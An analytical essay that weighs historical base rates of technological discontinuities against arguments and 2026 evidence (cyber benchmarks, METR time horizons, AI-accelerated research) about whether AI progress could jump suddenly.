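His first reason was that the jump has to come around human level. Another commenter made the same point to Sempere, and added that specific grounds for expecting a jump there could raise the number again. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes possible grounds. If computing power is the last obstacle, a jump requires that systems with slightly less of it be much less capable. If software is the last obstacle, a jump could happen even without a missing last part, if so few breakthroughs remain that each is a large share of the whole. The project counts "few" as at most two new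 paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs, compared with about three paradigms and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs in AI's history. It had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough, so these numbers are a rough guide.

Shah's second reason was that AI is about 60 years old and many people work on it, which he thought made jumps less likely. AI Impacts' data fit this loosely. Grace reports an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else. Features were also jumpier than measures closer to a product's main purpose, which presumably attract more effort. But she lists the effect of effort on discontinuities as an open question, and Shah acknowledged that nuclear weapons and spaceflight both took enormous effort.

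Shah's third reason was that nobody can point to something that should cause a jump, and he thought this was the main source of the disagreement with Yudkowsky. He believed that people could have predicted many of the jumps that came from exploiting new physics, though he conceded that this might be hindsight. The record on whether such jumps were predictable is mixed. Grace argues that the jump in speed from the intercontinental missile was plausibly foreseeable. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and an unpowered missile can cross an ocean only if it travels very fast, so the first one to make the crossing was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. The jump in superconductors was harder to foresee. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, yet in 1987 a new material superconducted at more than 90. There was only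 a little warning, from a similar material that had reached about 30 kelvin the year before.

Shah's last reason was the size of the jump. In the thought experiment, the first bomb able to destroy a city also destroys the Earth, and he thought the AI jump under discussion was similarly large, far larger than most of Sempere's twelve. But he acknowledged that AI will matter more than most technologies, so an ordinary jump in its abilities could have extraordinary effects. He also gave a higher probability to milder discontinuities, such as the world economy doubling in one year before it has ever doubled in four years.

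### Putting numbers on the reasons

Shah did not quantify any of this, but Sempere's model allows a test of the first two reasons. The calculation below, which is neither Shah's nor Sempere's, assumes that AI research began in 1956, that it had no big discontinuity in the 64 years to 2020, that the yearly rate is constant, and that a discontinuity is no more likely near human level than anywhere else.

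Start with a 24% chance that AI is a technology with a big jump in it, at 1% a year. Such a technology would get through 64 years without jumping with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. A technology with no jump in it would do so with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the chance that AI still has a big jump ahead is

(0.24 × 0.53) / (0.24 × 0.53 + 0.76) ≈ 14%

The chance that the jump falls in the next five years is then 0.14 × (1 − 0.99⁵), or about 0.7%, and for any later five-year window it is lower still. Other starting points give:

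| Starting chance of a jump | Yearly rate | Chance left after 64 years | Chance in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (big) | 1% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 24% (big) | 2% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 8% (large and robust) | 1% | 4% | 0.2% |

Doubling the yearly rate hardly changes the last column. A higher rate makes a jump in any given window more likely, but it also makes 64 years without a jump stronger evidence that none is coming. The 8% row counts only the larger jumps, as a rough allowance for Shah's fourth reason.

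The start date matters more. Sempere dated his technologies from their earliest precursors, and by that convention robotics begins in 1600 BC. If AI were equally old and the clock started in 1750, a 24% chance would fall to about 2%. Someone who thinks AI had already made a big jump before 2020 could not use this calculation, because the model covers only a technology's first big jump. The model also leaves out the crowding in Shah's second reason, which would lower the numbers further.

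On these assumptions 5% is a high estimate, about seven times what a five-year window would get if the risk were spread evenly. Anyone using Sempere's count to defend 5% would have to place about a third of the remaining 14% close to human level, and would need some reason to think that point is special.

Shah's caveat to his "way lower" also matters a lot. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the 0.7% and gives the other 10% to a view on which a jump near human level has a 50% chance. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.6%, and nearly all of it comes from the second view. Replacing 24% with 8% in the base rate then lowers the answer by less than half a percentage point, while moving another 10 percentage points of confidence to the second view almost doubles it.

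## Whether the history of other technologies bears on AI

A forecaster who assigns a 50% chance to a jump near human level must think AI differs in some important way from the technologies on Sempere's list. Bensinger made the strongest case for such a difference in the 2021 discussion, and Yudkowsky endorsed it.

### The bookstore argument

Bensinger argued that the general record of technology stops mattering once people know that they are "inventing a new human". He compared relying on that record to worrying that a bookstore may not have the right book because most stores don't sell books. The worry is silly because the customer already knows what kind of store it is. The first steam engine and the first telescope did not take over the world, but in his view that is not evidence about what a machine that can reason like a person would do. Its effects depend on how reasoning works, just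 as the power of the first nuclear bomb depended on nuclear physics.

He started from the familiar fact that human brains can do biochemistry and particle physics, though they evolved without any need for either. In his view, general intelligence has already taken over the world once. Yudkowsky likewise grouped future AI with humans and natural selection, but he thought these cases were too different, and the data too scarce, to yield a base rate.

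The analogy shows that a specific fact can replace a general rate, but only if it is relevant to the question. A customer who knows that a store sells books still doesn't know whether it stocks a particular title. Humans show that general intelligence can have enormous effects, but not how large the last step towards it will be when engineers build it. A forecaster still needs a good theory of intelligence or a record of similar steps to estimate that.

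Shah replied that if sudden, high-impact discoveries are rare across very many fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. Unless something suggests otherwise, that reason should hold for AI too. He gave the example of a randomly generated claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about Alice should put the chance below 10%, because most people don't have one. Learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween should raise that estimate a lot. Shah thought that forecasters knew nothing comparable about AI. He would change his mind if he saw evidence that human-level AI requires something as new as nuclear physics was to bomb-makers, but he guessed that it does not.

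Holden Karnofsky, another participant, raised a practical problem for Bensinger. Many start-ups have a plausible story about how they will revolutionise an industry, and each story also depends on facts about some physical domain. Karnofsky could not see how to give AI more than 5% on such grounds without giving the same to a huge number of start-ups, most of which will fail. His point shows that ignoring base rates would lead people to overrate start-ups in other fields, but it doesn't refute Bensinger, who can answer that general intelligence, unlike a new battery company, has a precedent.

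### Why crowded fields might progress smoothly

To explain Shah's regularity, Christiano argued that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that more valuable goals attract more people, which leads to the crowded fields where Shah also expects smooth progress. Even a completely new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a large field, people notice the new approach and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, so observers can see both progress smoothly as the gap narrows. Christiano cited solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples.

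One critic answered that software needs less work between idea and product than hardware does. A dangerous AI might need even less, because it could do harm without a user interface or the other features customers expect. Christiano accepted that private projects can look sudden from outside if they work for a long time before announcing anything.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the debate, applies the timescale of human evolution to AI. Humans split from their common ancestor with chimpanzees about seven million years ago, after most of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution had passed. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so small changes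 could bring large gains. AI companies do select for useful skills, so they should pick up such gains as they go. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

The summary also describes the problem with trading such comparisons, which it calls "reference class tennis". AI can be compared to the computer, which took decades to become useful, or to the nuclear bomb, which did not. Christiano's explanation suggests choosing between comparisons by how many capable people are already competing to improve the technology. By that standard, Sempere's list is a poor guide because it mixes crowded fields with neglected ones, and AI's own record since it became a large industry should be a better one.

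### Smooth for whom?

The commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* who had prompted Sempere's defence of radar thought even a perfect record of this kind would be "almost completely useless", since hindsight can make almost anything look smooth. The coronavirus pandemic was continuous in this sense, because case numbers rose along a smooth line that a few researchers were watching. The commenter suggested asking instead whether a change was too sudden for other large groups to respond to. For example, progress in ships may have been gradual for European shipbuilders but not for the Aztecs.

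Sempere answered that he was not explaining jumps away and that some of the criticism might apply better to AI Impacts. This defends his count but leaves open whose experience a forecast should describe. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark when its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed when it goes from 66 to 200. Although the rate is the same in both years, only someone who already had the right measure and knew which level mattered would have seen the second change coming.

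A smooth curve is therefore useful as a warning only if people choose the measure in advance and know roughly what its values mean in practice. Several groups now track AI with measures chosen in advance, so at least the first condition is met.

### AI's record since 2020

The argument over GPT-3 was partly about which measure to use. Its critics judged it by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. Charts from OpenAI's paper suggested that its prediction error had fallen in line with earlier models. Sempere pointed to the model's size and said it had crossed his own threshold for "scarily good".

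The commenters also disagreed about whether to count discontinuities caused by a sudden rise in spending. One pointed out that several of AI Impacts' discontinuities had this cause. Another agreed but wanted to treat these separately, because analysts can estimate how much more money anyone could plausibly spend. AI Impacts counts a jump whatever its cause, but the cause matters for forecasting, since a jump that requires a huge budget is easier to anticipate than one that requires a clever idea.

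The same disagreement arose in 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well models exploit known software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Even 13 months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

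An early internal version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, so some of the leap that outsiders saw was a series of smaller steps inside the company. This is consistent with Christiano's remark about private projects.

The change was still abrupt for people who maintain software. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch could not tell how much of this came from a better model, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. But Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, and raised four false alarms. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was on trend for its size and date, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was "effectively a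 trend break".

The trend in AI cyber capabilities was also changing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that these capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace. It was unclear whether the two models had started a new trend or made a one-time jump. AI Impacts would have trouble calling either result robust, because its test requires a well-established trend for comparison.

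Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people find manageable, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of this jump, though it looks like the clearest of all, because the test had no history before March and so there is no earlier rate to compare the gain with. A percentage score can also stay near zero while the underlying skill improves, then climb quickly once models can do the easier parts. The scores therefore show that models can go from failing a test to passing most of it in eight months, but not whether the underlying ability departed from its trend.

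### Why years are a poor unit for AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has one of the longest general records. It measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, ten years contain about 17 doublings:

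2^(120/7) ≈ 145,000

To count as a ten-year discontinuity, a new model would have to handle tasks about 145,000 times as long as the trend predicted. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. A model with a time horizon 145,000 times as long could complete tasks that would take one person nearly 400 years of full-time work.

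The requirement is even stranger at more recent growth rates. Poleg's *Old/New* gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, using data up to April 2026. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be a gain of about 330 million-fold.

Explosives show how much the unit matters. The Nagasaki bomb's 7,000-year jump was a gain of about 2,250 times over the best chemical explosives. The same multiple would be worth much less in a field that grows as fast as AI:

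| Trend | Doubling time | Gain needed for a ten-year jump | Value of a 2,250-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical explosives | 500 years or more | About 1% | About 7,000 years |
| AI time horizon, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 145,000 times | 6.5 years |
| AI time horizon since 2023 | 129 days | 330 million times | 3.9 years |

An AI advance as large as the atomic bomb's would therefore not even reach AI Impacts' lowest threshold. The absence of ten-year jumps from AI's recent record is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth in any sense that matters for safety. For the same reason, a base rate that comes mainly from slow-moving fields provides little information about how often AI will make a leap of a given size. Sempere's count partly avoids this problem because he judged jumps without dividing by the earlier rate, but this also means nobody can say exactly how large an AI advance would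 have to be to join his list.

Measuring in years is still useful to someone who extrapolates a fast trend. That person already expects enormous gains, and a lead of seven months means seven months less to prepare. But then the threshold should depend on how long a response takes, since losing seven months could matter a great deal to people who need a year to secure their software.

The estimate is also fragile. When METR added tasks and changed its testing software, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That revision alone raises a ten-year jump from about 5 million times to about 250 million times. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, so the record is least certain for the longest tasks, which now matter most.

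### When AI does the research

Sempere suggested that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research. By late 2026 that condition was weakening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

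The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

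Taken at face value, the estimate describes an acceleration and not a discontinuity, because only the slope of the trend changed. After one year at 1.9 times the old pace, the models are 0.9 years ahead of the old trend:

1.9 × 1 − 1 = 0.9

At a constant 1.9 times the old pace, a ten-year lead would take about 11 years to build up. It would be spread over many models, each only slightly ahead of what one would expect from the last few. For the whole lead to appear between two models released three months apart, progress would have to run at about 41 times the old pace ((10 + 0.25) / 0.25 = 41), which a feedback loop could in principle produce.

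An industry's growth can also accelerate when no company in it is growing faster. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases.

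METR's finding fits Christiano's expectation that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it. It doesn't settle what happens next, because Yudkowsky's argument was about the later stage, when the researchers themselves become faster and smarter. He saw no reason for a trend set by human researchers to continue at the same calendar pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away.

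Faster research also changes what Sempere's yearly rate means. Suppose that jumps depend on how much research gets done and not on how many years pass. His 30% chance of a large and robust jump, at 2% a year, gives 2.9% over five years at the old pace. If research runs twice as fast, five years contain ten years' worth of it, and the chance becomes

0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 5.5%

At ten times the old pace it would be about 19%. Sempere did not make this conversion, which assumes that AI researchers produce discontinuities about as often as human researchers do for the same amount of progress. His 50 technologies provide no test of that assumption, because people did the research on all of them.
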